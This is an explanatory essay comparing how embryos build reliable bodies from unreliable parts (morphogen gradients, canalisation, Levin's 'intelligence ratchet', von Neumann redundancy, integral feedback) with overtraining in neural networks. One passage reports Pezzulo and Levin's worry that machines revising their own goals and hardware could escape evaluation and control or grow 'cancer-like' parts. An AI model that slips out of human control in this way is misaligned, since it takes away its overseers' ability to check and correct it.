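# How Embryos Build Reliably from Unreliable Parts, and Whether Overtrained Networks Can Learn from It

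## How a body is built without a blueprint, and what overtraining means

In embryonic development, a single cell, the fertilised egg, becomes a body. A human body has about 37 trillion cells of more than 200 types, according to *Quantitative Aspects of the Human Cell Proteome*. Development reaches much the same result each time, even though molecules inside cells collide at random, some cells die along the way, and temperature, food and genes differ from one embryo to the next. Biologists have long asked how such unreliable parts produce such a reliable outcome. Some researchers now contrast development with machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program fits a set of examples. They argue that artificial neural networks, the dominant kind of machine learning system, end up fitted too closely to their training, and that engineers should borrow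 from the embryo. Judging that argument requires care with the word "overtrained", which has at least three different meanings.

### From one cell to a body

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, usually to make a protein. Almost all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and a liver cell differs from a nerve cell because different genes are active in it. Transcription factors control much of this activity. They are proteins that bind to particular DNA sequences and raise or lower the rate at which the cell copies nearby genes. Because transcription factors are also made from genes, genes can switch one another on and off. Biologists call a set of genes that interact this way a gene regulatory network.

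The classic example, given in *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024), is a group of bacterial genes that becomes active only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. The activity of most genes ranges from low to high instead of switching between off and on, and it fluctuates by chance. A large network of such genes still tends to settle into one of a limited number of stable patterns of activity, which correspond to cell types.

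The human embryo shows how a network gets pushed towards one pattern or another. For its first three divisions the embryo depends mainly on material that the mother left in the egg, and its own genes come on between the four-cell and eight-cell stages. At around ten cells it tightens into a compact ball, in which some cells have a face that touches no other cell and others have neighbours on every side. *Early human development and stem cell-based human embryo models* (Shahbazi and Pasque, 2024) describes what happens next. In an outer cell, certain proteins gather at the free face, and this asymmetry shuts off a chain of enzymes called the HIPPO pathway. The protein YAP1 then moves into the nucleus, where it and a partner switch on the gene GATA3, and the cell starts to become trophectoderm, the tissue that later forms the placenta. An inner cell has no free face, so YAP1 stays out of the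 nucleus and GATA3 stays off. In experiments, blocking the asymmetry or removing GATA3 disturbed the formation of trophectoderm, though another study found a route that does not need GATA3, so this sequence is not complete. At this point the cell responds only to whether it has a free face, and no step in the sequence refers to a placenta.

Cells also respond to signals from a distance. In many tissues one group of cells releases a protein that spreads outwards and breaks down as it goes, so that cells farther away meet less of it. Such a substance is a morphogen. In 1968 the biologist Lewis Wolpert explained the idea with a French flag: cells that meet more than a high threshold of the morphogen take on one identity (blue), cells between the high and low thresholds a second (white), and the rest a third (red). As Simsek and Özbudak (2022), in *Patterning principles of morphogen gradients*,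 explain, a morphogen that breaks down throughout the tissue forms an exponential gradient,

C(x) = A · e^(−x/λ),

where A is the concentration at the source, x the distance from it, and λ the distance over which the concentration falls to about 37% of its value. A boundary between two identities forms where C equals some threshold θ, which puts it at x = λ · ln(A/θ). Bicoid, the first morphogen that biologists discovered, forms a gradient of this kind from the head end of the fruit fly embryo and helps to place the fold behind the future head.

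According to the formula, doubling the morphogen a source releases shifts every boundary outwards by λ · ln 2, or about 0.69λ. Real gradients are more complicated (Bicoid acts on the embryo before its gradient reaches a steady state), but a fly that relied on a single gradient alone would have its parts in different places whenever the dose varied. Some other mechanism must hold the boundaries in place, and biologists disagree about how general it is.

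Boundaries alone don't give a body its shape. Cells produce the shape of a body or organ largely by pushing and pulling on one another, a process called morphogenesis. The brain and spinal cord, for example, begin as a flat sheet of cells. *The cellular dynamics of neural tube formation* (van der Spuy, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how these cells slide in between their neighbours, which makes the sheet narrower and longer. Cells then contract a mesh of protein fibres at their upper ends, which turns them from columns into wedges and bends the sheet. The edges rise, meet and fuse into a tube. In chick embryos, dying cells also help because each one shortens as it dies and pulls the surface inwards. When experimenters prevented these deaths, the sheet failed to bend at those points. The process is reliable but sometimes fails, and about 300,000 babies a year are born with neural tube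 defects.

Local events of this sort can organise suitable cells, under suitable conditions, into something like a week-old embryo without a prior arrangement. When researchers place about 50 human stem cells in a tiny well, with chemicals that block a few signalling pathways, the clump can become a blastoid within four days. A blastoid is a hollow ball that resembles a week-old embryo, with its three founding tissues in roughly the right proportions. The added chemicals are partly responsible for this result, and Shahbazi and Pasque report that blastoids that grow on for two or three weeks look markedly different from natural embryos.

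### Blueprint, program, recipe

In 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the sequencing of the human genome, the complete set of human DNA, and called it a "working blueprint". People still commonly call the genome a blueprint. The parts of a blueprint correspond one to one to the parts of the finished object, so a window on the paper stands for a window in the wall.

The genome does contain something like a blueprint at the smallest scale. Humans have 19,000 to 22,000 protein-coding genes, probably nearer the lower number, according to *More than 2,500 coding genes in the human reference gene set*. Each lists the amino acids of a protein in order, and Mitchell and Cheney accept that a gene is literally a kind of blueprint for its protein. But protein-coding sequences make up less than 3% of the genome. Much of the rest has to do with when and where cells use the genes. *Annotation of cis-regulatory-associated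 histone modifications in the genomes of two Thoroughbred stallions* cites a catalogue of nearly 400,000 enhancers and 70,000 promoters, both regulatory sequences, in human DNA. Neither the proteins nor the regulatory sequences correspond to an eye or a kidney.

Damage to one gene can disrupt a behaviour even if the gene isn't a plan for that behaviour. Newspapers have called FOXP2 a language gene because people with a damaged copy have trouble speaking. Pioneer Works' *Myth of the Genetic Blueprint*, an essay based on interviews with biologists, explains that FOXP2 encodes a transcription factor with probably hundreds of target genes, and that mice without it are runts with deformed brains and weak lungs, most of which die within a month.

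The human genome is also too small to list the type and position of every cell in the body. One copy has about three billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, so it holds at most about six billion bits. The body has about 37 trillion cells, which leaves about one bit for every six thousand cells.

The same essay describes experiments by Anaïs Bailles, a biologist in Dresden, on Hydra, a small freshwater polyp. Bailles shreds as many as fifty animals and presses the cells together, and the lump grows into one living animal, sometimes with extra heads. This works even with cells from two strains that biologists once took for separate species, in which case no single genome could be the blueprint. Because both strains were Hydra, and so was the result, the experiment is evidence against a blueprint but not against the importance of Hydra DNA.

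In 1961, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and, separately, the geneticists François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed the idea of a genetic program. It improves on the blueprint because it includes time. Development runs through steps in a regular order, and some genes behave like logical switches. But a program in the modern sense is an explicit list of instructions that gives the same result every time. Embryos with identical genomes still differ in detail, even in conditions as equal as a laboratory can make them. Kevin Mitchell, for example, found a mutation in flies that makes certain nerve cells miss their usual muscles only some of the time.

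A genetic program would also need a computer to run it. Jacob and Monod treated the organism as that computer, but the organism is what the program is supposed to produce. *Biophysics and systems biology* concludes that DNA alone does not contain the full logic of a program and is better described as a database. What the cell reads from this database changes the cell, which changes what it can read next.

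The recipe comes closest of the familiar metaphors for the genome. A recipe does not describe the cake, and it leaves out the chemistry of baking because that happens in the oven anyway. In the same way, the genome need not encode the stickiness of membranes or the laws of diffusion. Two cakes from one recipe also differ slightly, as do two embryos with the same genome. But a recipe needs a cook who reads it, measures the flour and knows what a cake is, and an embryo has no cook. Mitchell and Cheney also argue that all these metaphors are too vague to calculate with, and they propose treating the genome as a generative model, like those that produce new images after training on old ones.

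The genome is still a major influence. Mitchell insists in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion w/ Kevin Mitchell, Nick Cheney, & Ben Hartl* that cats have kittens and dogs have puppies because of their DNA. The physics is the same for both animals. The egg also contributes proteins and chromosome packaging, but the mother's DNA directed the making of those too. So the genome determines which kind of animal develops, within a range of variation, by constraining a process whose details it does not specify.

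### Words for reliability and for change

Robustness means reaching the same outcome despite changes in genes, surroundings or the behaviour of the parts. A standard example is the number of whiskers on a mouse, which hardly varies between animals. Canalisation is the evolved tendency of development to reach a standard outcome despite disturbance. Many biologists use the two words interchangeably, but it helps to reserve robustness for the result and canalisation for the evolved tendency behind it.

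The idea of canalisation goes back to the embryologist Conrad Waddington, who in 1957 drew a cell as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys. The ball stays in its valley after small knocks, but a large one may push it into another. In *Evolution of phenocopying in a dynamical model of developmental trajectories*, Matsushita and Raju (2026) note that ordinary fluctuations leave a fly's body plan unchanged, whereas a severe shock, such as extreme heat at the wrong moment, can turn its balancing organs into a second pair of wings. The shocked flies often look like known mutants, which suggests that the hillside has only certain other valleys.

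Plasticity has two senses that are easy to confuse. Developmental plasticity is a developing organism's ability to change its course or form in response to circumstances. In a week-old human embryo, for instance, cells on their way to becoming placenta can still become inner cells. Network plasticity is an artificial neural network's ability to keep learning new things, as when a network trained on French learns Finnish as quickly as an untrained one would. Developmental plasticity is compatible with robustness, and a body often reaches its usual form because its cells can change course.

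This is clearest in regulative development, in which the remaining cells make up for cells that are lost, added or moved. If an experimenter separates the cells of a four-cell sea urchin embryo, each grows into a small but otherwise normal larva. In mosaic development, each cell's fate is largely settled early, so a snail embryo that loses an early cell later lacks the structures that cell would have formed. *Molecular asymmetry in the cephalochordate embryo revealed by single-blastomere transcriptome profiling* gives both examples and treats the two modes as ends of a scale.

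Even the worm *C. elegans* falls between mosaic and regulatory development, although its cells divide in the same pattern in every individual and many thought it was purely mosaic. *Assessing the relative contributions of mosaic and regulatory developmental modes* (Song and Villoutreix, 2025) compared the proteins in each worm cell with those of its relatives and with those of cells in similar neighbourhoods. Ancestry mattered in every tissue. Neighbourhood mattered at different times in different tissues, but never in the intestine during the hours studied. These are correlations, and regular neighbourhoods can result from regular ancestry, so the exact contribution of each is debatable.

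### How a network learns, and three ways to overtrain it

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer feeds in an example, such as the opening of a sentence, and compares the network's output with the right answer, such as the next word. A number called the loss, L, measures the error. The computer then works out, for each weight w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

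w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. Language models go through a first stage of this kind, pre-training, on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a new task, for instance following instructions.

A trained network is then given cases it has not seen. Some resemble its training examples. Others are out of distribution, meaning unlike the cases a system was trained or selected on. For example, a network that learned to recognise cows in green fields might be shown a cow on a beach. Whether a case is out of distribution depends on which training one has in mind. Researchers who fine-tune a language model on instructions may call a school science quiz out of distribution, even though the model's pre-training text included a lot of school science.

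The oldest meaning of "overtrained" is overfitting, which is fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new examples suffers. Suppose ten measurements lie near a straight line, each slightly off because of a poor instrument. A curve with enough bends can pass through all ten exactly, but it will predict the eleventh badly because it also fits the instrument's errors. Many modern networks are overparameterised (they have more weights than they need to fit their training data exactly), so they could overfit in the same way. To test for this, researchers hold back some examples of the same kind and check whether the error on them rises while the error on the training set falls.

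Overtraining can also mean training a network for so long that later changes to it do more harm. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used released copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, saved at many points in pre-training. They fine-tuned each copy in the same way to follow instructions. Afterwards, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of reasoning.

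Before fine-tuning, the longer-trained copies were better on every test, so this was not overfitting. To look for the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. If L(T) is the loss after T tokens of pre-training and D(T) is the loss added by a later change, the final loss is L(T) + D(T). As T grows, L falls and D rises, and once D rises faster than L falls, more pre-training makes the final model worse. The effect is modest and depends on scale. A sibling model with seven billion weights did not show it at up to 3 trillion tokens.

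Critics of machine learning usually have a third complaint in mind, that a network is tied to the tasks and rewards it has already seen. (A reward is the score a system receives in reinforcement learning, where it learns by trial and error.) For example, a program that has learned to run a warehouse whose exits are all on the east side might keep heading east after the owner moves them. It has memorised no noise, and it may handle new orders in the old warehouse perfectly and even retrain quickly. It could therefore pass tests for both overfitting and damage under fine-tuning, and only a changed task would reveal the problem. For the same reason, showing that long pre-training makes a model fragile does not prove that the model cannot cope with novelty.

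### Where the views part

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, calls living material an "unreliable substrate". He argues that because its parts keep changing, each embryo has to build a working body afresh from whatever parts it has. Other biologists attribute robustness to specific control mechanisms that evolved by natural selection. *Determinative Developmental Cell Lineages Are Robust to Cell Deaths* lists several, including duplicate genes, proteins that buffer disturbances and feedback in the signals between cells. Mitchell, Cheney and others regard evolution as a form of learning that generalises from past cases much as network training does. On that view, embryos and machines differ less than they seem to.

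These views differ on four questions. Do embryos reach good outcomes in situations that none of their ancestors met, or do they only correct familiar kinds of damage? Does noise in the parts produce robust and general solutions, or is it mainly a nuisance that good mechanisms suppress? Are trained networks tied to their training history, and if so, in which sense of overtraining? Are machines that grow or repair themselves more robust than machines that engineers design in full?

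## The view that unreliable parts force each embryo to solve its problem anew

Michael Levin's argument starts from the fact that living material changes. Genes mutate, and cells age, die and are replaced. A lineage that depended on repeating its past exactly would fail as soon as some part came out differently. In *Darwin's agential materials*, Levin (2023) notes that an embryo may have too many or too few cells, cells of the wrong size with extra copies of the genome, organs that start in the wrong places, or an early signalling step that went wrong. Amphibian embryos have coped with these kinds of disruption in the laboratory. Levin concludes that development follows a rule he calls "Play the Hand you're Dealt", working with whatever parts and surroundings it has, within a broad but limited range.

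The variation has been observed, but it doesn't follow that each embryo must find a new solution. A thermostat copes with weather that nobody forecast by doing the same thing every time. Likewise, if cell number varied in every generation of an embryo's ancestors, natural selection could have supplied a fixed correction for it. Unreliable parts therefore show only that embryos need some means of correction. Levin's stronger claim requires embryos to correct kinds of disturbance their lineage never met, which is why so much of his case rests on experiments with very strange disturbances.

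### The bow-tie

An animal does not hand its body on to its offspring. It produces an egg, which has to grow into a body again. Levin (2024), in *Self-Improvising Memory*, compares this to a bow-tie: a great deal of information narrows to a small knot and then widens out. Some neural networks have the same shape. An autoencoder squeezes a photograph into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the photograph from the list, keeping the main features and losing fine detail. In development the parent is one side of the bow-tie, the egg is the knot, and the offspring is the other side. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe the inheritance as "a compressed set of prompts". (Giovanni Pezzulo is a cognitive scientist in Rome.)

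Levin also concludes from this compression that an embryo interprets its genome. Good compression removes repetition, so what remains looks increasingly random and doesn't include an explanation of its meaning. The receiver has to supply the context. Levin holds that the test of a good interpretation is salience (usefulness in present circumstances), not fidelity to the past. One of his examples is the drug monensin, which triggers tail growth in tadpoles but leg growth in young frogs.

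Compression alone does not require this kind of creativity. A computer unpacks a compressed file with a fixed program and gets the same result each time. An egg also contains the machinery that does the unpacking, and Levin himself says that evolution shapes this decoder along with the message. A bow-tie could therefore have a routine decoder. To get from compression to improvisation, Levin also needs the premise that the decoder's own parts and surroundings vary in ways that no routine could cover.

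Some of the disagreement is about words. Pezzulo and Levin use "goal" in the sense of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A system has a goal if it acts to reduce its distance from a preferred state. This doesn't require awareness, so even a thermostat has a goal. A "problem" is whatever keeps the system from reaching that state. These metaphors are partly testable, because an experimenter can disturb an embryo and see whether it reaches the usual form by an unusual route. "Interpret" can mean that a cell's response to a signal depends on the cell's state and position, which any biologist would accept. It can also mean that the cell works out what the signal should mean. The monensin result supports only the first meaning.

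Levin defends the vocabulary as a source of experiments, such as trying to change the form that cells restore without changing their genes. He also says the 2024 paper gives the "strongest versions" of his claims, and that a more moderate version, closer to the conventional picture, may be the most useful.

### How competent cells hide defects from selection

Natural selection favours or removes genes only through the bodies they help to build. Suppose a mutation puts a tadpole's mouth out of place but improves some other organ. If the mouth moves back as the face develops, the animal survives and passes the mutation on. Levin distinguishes genes that specify features directly, the structural genome, from genes that let cells correct errors. As correction improves, an animal's success depends less on its structural genes, so defects in those genes accumulate. Mutations that improve correction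 then bring a larger advantage, and better correction hides still more defects. Levin calls this loop an intelligence ratchet.

Some simple arithmetic makes the reasoning clearer. Let e be the error that the structural genes would leave in the body, and c the fraction of it that cells correct. The remaining error is

r = (1 − c) · e.

A small reduction in e lowers r by (1 − c) times that amount, and a small increase in c lowers r by e times that amount. Improving correction therefore lowers r by e/(1 − c) times as much as an equal improvement in structure. This ratio grows fivefold as c rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even if e stays the same, and grows further as hidden defects raise e.

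The arithmetic leaves out two facts about correction: it uses energy, and it depends on genes that also mutate. Competent cells therefore hide only part of the genome from selection. The loop will stall if each further improvement in correction is harder to find or takes more energy to run than the last. Levin accepts that other forces oppose the ratchet. His argument is sound as an account of what could happen, and he supports it with computer simulations, but neither shows how far the ratchet has gone in any real lineage.

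### From roundworm to flatworm

Levin thinks that the ratchet has run further in some animals than in others. He places it as least advanced in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has a fixed pattern of cell divisions, further along in amphibians and embryonic mammals, and furthest in planarians. Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small fragment, resist cancer and do not appear to age.

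Planarians are the most striking case because their genomes are so disordered. Many reproduce by splitting in two, so any mutation that does not kill a stem cell can pass to the next generation. Even cells in the same worm can have different numbers of chromosomes. Yet the worms keep their shape, although about a third of their cells are stem cells, which might be expected to cause a lot of cancer. Levin's explanation is that their lineage came to depend on machinery that restores the body almost regardless of the state of the genes. He adds that biologists have many mutant strains of flies and mice with abnormal bodies but know of none in planarians. They have also struggled for decades to insert genes into planarians. The only lasting abnormal strains have two heads, or unpredictably one or two, and experimenters made them by disturbing the worms' physiology, not their DNA.

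These facts fit the ratchet, but they also fit other explanations. An animal with so many stem cells has plenty of raw material for repair. Splitting would make a genome messy whether or not the mess ever led to better repair. It also prevents the crosses that geneticists normally use to expose hidden mutations, which could be part of why they have found no misshapen mutants. Comparing a few very different animals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

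The scale is also imprecise. Levin describes what varies along it as the "willingness to confabulate in anatomical space", which is a metaphor, not a measurable quantity. He warns that *C. elegans* may be less hardwired than it looks, because biologists have seldom tested it for flexibility. Song and Villoutreix's evidence that a worm cell's neighbours may matter as well as its ancestry supports this possibility.

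### A memory that survives metamorphosis

Levin extends the argument from bodies to memories. A caterpillar breaks down much of its brain as it turns into a moth or butterfly, yet some of what it learned survives. The best-known evidence is an experiment Douglas Blackiston and colleagues published in 2008. They gave caterpillars of the tobacco hornworm, a large moth, electric shocks together with a smell, then let them choose between the two arms of a Y-shaped apparatus. The caterpillars learned to avoid the smell and still avoided it as moths. Traces of the chemical on the insects did not explain this, because washing the pupae of trained caterpillars did not remove the aversion, and applying the chemical to the pupae of untrained ones did not create it.

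Levin is interested in how the memory can be useful to the new animal. A caterpillar that has learned to crawl towards a coloured disk to find leaves becomes an insect that flies, sees differently and drinks nectar. Levin infers that the insect keeps the general lesson (food is near this colour) and adapts it to its new body.

Blackiston and colleagues tested something simpler. Their moths had to act on an old aversion with a new body, but the smell was still a warning, so they did not have to find a new meaning in it. Caterpillars that learned the aversion two moults earlier kept it until metamorphosis but did not show it as moths. This suggests that the lasting memory depends on parts of the brain that form late in the caterpillar's life and survive into the adult. If so, the memory lasted at least partly because some of its physical basis survived, which is rather different from the lesson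 Levin takes from the experiment.

### Computers that keep their parts still

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by hiding the unreliability. A memory chip can store extra bits that let the machine detect and repair a flipped bit. Abstraction layers let a programmer add two numbers without knowing which transistors are involved. Engineers design each layer as if the one below it never changed. Levin contrasts this with life, where each level has to manage parts that do change, and where the same molecule or signal can serve several purposes at once. He says that evolution, seen as a long learning process, "does not over-train on its priors". By over-training he means becoming tied to past conditions, not overfitting or fragility under fine-tuning.

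The contrast is partly one of degree, because cells also correct errors, as when enzymes proofread newly copied DNA. Extending the argument from computers to neural networks raises a bigger difficulty. Error correction keeps the hardware reliable, but the weights of a network running on it change throughout training. Reliable chips do not prevent a program from learning or adapting, so they cannot by themselves explain why a network fails when its task changes. Levin would need to show that something about the network or its training causes the failure.

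Pezzulo and Levin try to supply this by listing five principles of living things and comparing each with current practice in machine learning.

- **Autonomy.** Organisms act, explore and maintain their own goals from the start. Machines would choose more of their own experience, where engineers now select the data and the objective.
- **Self-assembly from active parts.** Bodies consist of cells that themselves sense and act. An AI system would consist of many semi-independent components and would build new skills on top of old ones.
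- **Continuous rebuilding.** Organisms keep working by replacing and reorganising themselves.
- **Use of physical constraints.** Bodies exploit limits on energy and the mechanics of their materials. Engineers could likewise build physical laws or energy limits into a system to narrow the range of solutions it has to search.
- **Pervasive signalling.** Signals allow a state of the whole body to guide its parts. In a machine, overall goals would reshape local processing, which at present mostly follows fixed rules.

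Continuous rebuilding departs furthest from present methods. Ordinary training changes a network's weights, but engineers decide how the weights connect and what the loss measures. Continual learning, a family of methods for teaching a network new things without losing the old ones, normally leaves both decisions to engineers too. Pezzulo and Levin want systems that can revise their models, their memories and even their goals "within protected constraints", and that can eventually redefine the problem they are working on. They attribute part of current systems' fragility to the assumption that each internal state has a single meaning, usually one that people assign from outside the system.

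They also point out a serious problem. If a machine keeps changing both its program and the hardware that runs it, it becomes unclear when it is still the same program, and how anyone could reliably evaluate or control it. They add that machines with more autonomous parts could one day develop something like cancer, in which cells stop supporting the body and grow independently. The protected constraints are supposed to keep a self-rebuilding machine coherent, but the paper offers no method for making them.

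Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that active learning, self-play and increasingly autonomous software around AI models already move in the direction they recommend. They report no experiment that compares a machine built on the five principles with an ordinary one. Levin's laboratory receives sponsored research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work in bio-inspired AI. They declare this as a competing interest, and it bears more on their advice to engineers than on the biology.

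### Machine learning as evolutionary theory without development

Zeki Doruk Erden and Boi Faltings, computer scientists in Lausanne, reach similar advice through the history of biology. Their paper *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) compares machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that joined natural selection to genetics. The Modern Synthesis explains how gene frequencies change in a population, but not how genes produce a body. Evolutionary developmental biology, or evo-devo, studies how genes do this, and has shown that a small change in gene regulation can redeploy an existing process. Their shorter paper, *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), gives the example of fruit flies that grew eye-like structures on their wings after experimenters changed the regulation of eye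 development.

Erden and Faltings see the same neglect in machine learning, which improves an average score by small steps and pays little attention to the structure inside the network. They argue that this makes networks hard to understand and causes them to lose old skills when they learn new ones. They propose three remedies from evo-devo. First, a system should be able to regulate its connections by switching them on or off or reversing them. Second, components should have weak linkage, meaning that they communicate through simple signals and so can be recombined. Third, learning should generate new variants locally, where the system needs them, and then select among them.

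One of their two designs shows how regulation could help. A weight normally follows the average gradient over all m examples,

∂C/∂w = (1/m) · Σ ∂Cᵢ/∂w,

where Cᵢ is the error on example i. Suppose two inputs can each be +1 or −1, and the output should be +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Take a direct connection from the second input to the output. When the first input is −1, the output should copy the second input, so the examples push the weight up. When the first input is +1, the output should be the opposite of the second, so the examples push the weight down. The pushes cancel and the weight stays at zero, even though the network is getting the task wrong.

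Erden and Faltings's method looks for connections where the average push is near zero but the individual pushes are large, and replaces each with a new unit that multiplies the signal by a factor that another input controls. Here the unit learns to reverse the signal whenever the first input is +1, which solves the task. They compare this to a gene switch that lets one genome produce different traits in different conditions instead of a single compromise. They prove that this growth continues until no product of the available inputs correlates with the remaining pushes on the connection. They suspect that this guarantees the best possible solution, but they have not proved it.

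Their other design addresses the loss of old skills. When an event needs explaining, the system links it to everything that was present at the time, then later drops the links that prove unnecessary. Dropping a link does not change the system's response to earlier cases, but a one-off step that adds conditions suppressing the event can. The design handles variables that are on, off or unobserved, not the continuous values of ordinary networks. Erden and Faltings concede that two of the early systems built on these ideas "run into some size issues".

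The designs show that the principles can work in small cases, but the historical analogy is weaker support than it seems. Erden and Faltings say the mapping is not one-to-one. The Modern Synthesis lacked an explanation of modular bodies, but evolution had been producing them all along. A network that loses old skills lacks the ability to keep them, and a theory that explained modular bodies need not give a network that ability. Erden and Faltings also underrate what networks can already reuse when they say that earlier learning offers little beyond a good starting point. For a pre-trained language model, that starting point is most of what makes fine-tuning work.

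Their main complaint is also nearly the opposite of Levin's. A network that loses old skills keeps too little of its training history, while Levin worries that machines are tied too closely to theirs. A network could have both faults, but forgetting is not evidence that it is overtrained in Levin's sense.

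## The view that robustness comes from specific evolved control mechanisms

Many systems biologists, who study how the parts of cells and bodies work together, think an embryo can correct errors with fixed mechanisms alone, without the improvisation Levin describes. In their view, each correction comes from a specific evolved circuit that protects against certain disturbances and fails against others.

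Waddington noticed in 1942 that ordinary animals vary less than mutants. He attributed this to canalisation but couldn't say what produced it. In the late 1990s Naama Barkai, Uri Alon and Stanislas Leibler described a circuit in bacteria that keeps one property steady while its parts vary. The control engineer John Doyle and his colleagues recognised it as a design that engineers already used. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano argued that a handful of such devices recur throughout biology, chiefly feedback, spare parts and barriers that stop damage from spreading.

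### Spare copies and unlike substitutes

The simplest protection against a faulty part is to have several of them. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how far this can go. Suppose that three copies of a part each give the wrong answer with probability p, independently of one another, and that the machine accepts the majority answer. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail:

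3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p = 0.1, the majority is wrong with probability 0.028, a little over a quarter of the original error. If p = 0.01, the probability is 0.000298, about one thirty-fourth of the original. Voting reduces error by a much larger factor when the parts are more reliable, and at p = 0.5 it does not help at all.

Something has to count the votes, though, and that part can fail too. If the voter errs with probability ε, the final error is

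ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³),

which can't fall below ε however good the copies are. With p = 0.01 and a voter that also errs 1% of the time, the result is 0.0103. Three copies and a voter then do slightly worse than a single part.

In a long computation the errors of one step feed into the next, so von Neumann asked whether repeated voting could hold the error at a steady level. Setting the error after a vote equal to the error before it gives

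½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))),

which is a real number below one half only if ε is less than 1/6. A voter worse than that gradually turns any signal into a coin toss. The other parts of a real machine add errors as well, and von Neumann's proof for a complete network needed ε below 0.73%. His construction also roughly tripled the number of parts for every further step. A computation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

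Von Neumann then found a scheme that needed fewer parts. Each signal travels on a bundle of lines, which counts as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. Extra stages after each operation push the bundle back towards one extreme. If the basic parts fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 lines still goes wrong about 3% of the time, but a bundle of 10,000 goes wrong about three times in ten billion. This scheme also works only if the error rate per part is below a threshold, here 1.07%. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who knew von Neumann, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than real brains were likely to have.

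Bodies have spare copies, including two of most genes and very many cells in each organ, but the arithmetic above assumes the copies fail independently. If something disables all the copies together one time in 200, the group fails at least one time in 200, however many copies it contains. According to *The Stability of Biological Systems*, von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whisky, enough to change the firing thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. Whisky reaches all the neurons at once, so a majority vote among them helps little. Von Neumann thought his bundles followed "too slavishly a fixed plan of construction" to be a good description of a nervous system.

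Different parts that can do the same job offer some protection against shared failures, because what disables one may spare another. Biologists call this degeneracy, to distinguish it from redundancy among identical copies. In the early fruit fly embryo, for example, the head-to-tail pattern depends on three systems that the mother sets up in the egg. Bicoid is most concentrated at the head end, Nanos acts from the tail end, and Torso acts at both ends. Wieschaus (2026), in *Maternal patterning in early Drosophila embryos*, made embryos in which only one of the three varied along the body while the other two were uniform. Variation in any one system could produce a normal sequence of abdominal segments, and the three sequences overlapped around segments five and six. Either Torso or Nanos could organise the rear of the gut, because both reduce the same protein, Capicua, at the tail.

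Wieschaus calls this redundancy, but it is degeneracy in the sense used here, because the three systems use different molecules and have differently shaped gradients. It is also incomplete, since no single system produced a whole abdomen and the result depended on how the experimenter had set the levels of the other two.

### Feedback that adds up its own errors

Spare parts limit the effect of a failure, whereas feedback can cancel it. Let x be the amount of some protein that a cell has to keep near a target x₀, and let z be a molecule that raises its production:

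dx/dt = a·z − b·x

dz/dt = x₀ − x.

Here a is the strength of z's effect and b is the rate at which x breaks down. Because z rises when x is below target and falls when x is above it, z is a running total of past errors. That total is an integral, so engineers call the arrangement integral feedback.

If a = 2, b = 1 and x₀ = 10, the system is at rest when x = 10 and z = 5, since production (2 × 5) then equals breakdown (1 × 10). A mutation or a cold day might then halve a. If z stayed at 5, x would settle at 5, half its proper level. With feedback, z rises as x falls. After about 1.2 units of time, x reaches its lowest point, 7.3, then climbs, overshoots to about 10.4 and settles at 10, by which time z has doubled to 10. x can't settle at any other level, because z stops changing only when x equals x₀. Neither a nor b affects this, so the cell doesn't need to set either precisely or detect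 which one changed.

The target has no such protection, and if x₀ drifts, x will follow. The second equation also requires z to disappear at a rate that doesn't depend on how much z there is. Real cells can come close to this, as *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* explains, if the enzyme that destroys z is working at full capacity. If z also leaks away in proportion to its amount, so that dz/dt = x₀ − x − 0.1z, then x rests at 9.52 before a is halved and at 9.09 after, a drop of 4.5%. With no feedback, the drop would be 50%. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell.

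The bacterium *E. coli* is the best-studied case. It swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new direction. It is too small to compare the amount of food at its two ends, so it compares the amount over time and tumbles less often while conditions improve. This works only if the tumbling rate returns to its usual level whenever the food concentration holds steady, whether high or low. In *E. coli*, the rate does so across concentrations spanning five orders of magnitude.

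Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a course chapter based on Alon's textbook, compares two possible designs. An enzyme called CheR adds small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the cell's food receptors, which makes them more active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. If CheB removes them from active and inactive receptors alike, the tumbling rate returns to normal only when the amounts of the two enzymes happen to suit that particular change in food. But if CheB acts only on active receptors, and CheR works at full capacity, the number of tags behaves like z in the equations and receptor activity behaves like x. At rest the activity is

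K·R/(B − R),

where R and B are the top speeds at which the enzymes add and remove tags, and K is a constant that describes how readily CheB binds its target. The food concentration does not appear in the formula. Yi, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified the design as integral feedback.

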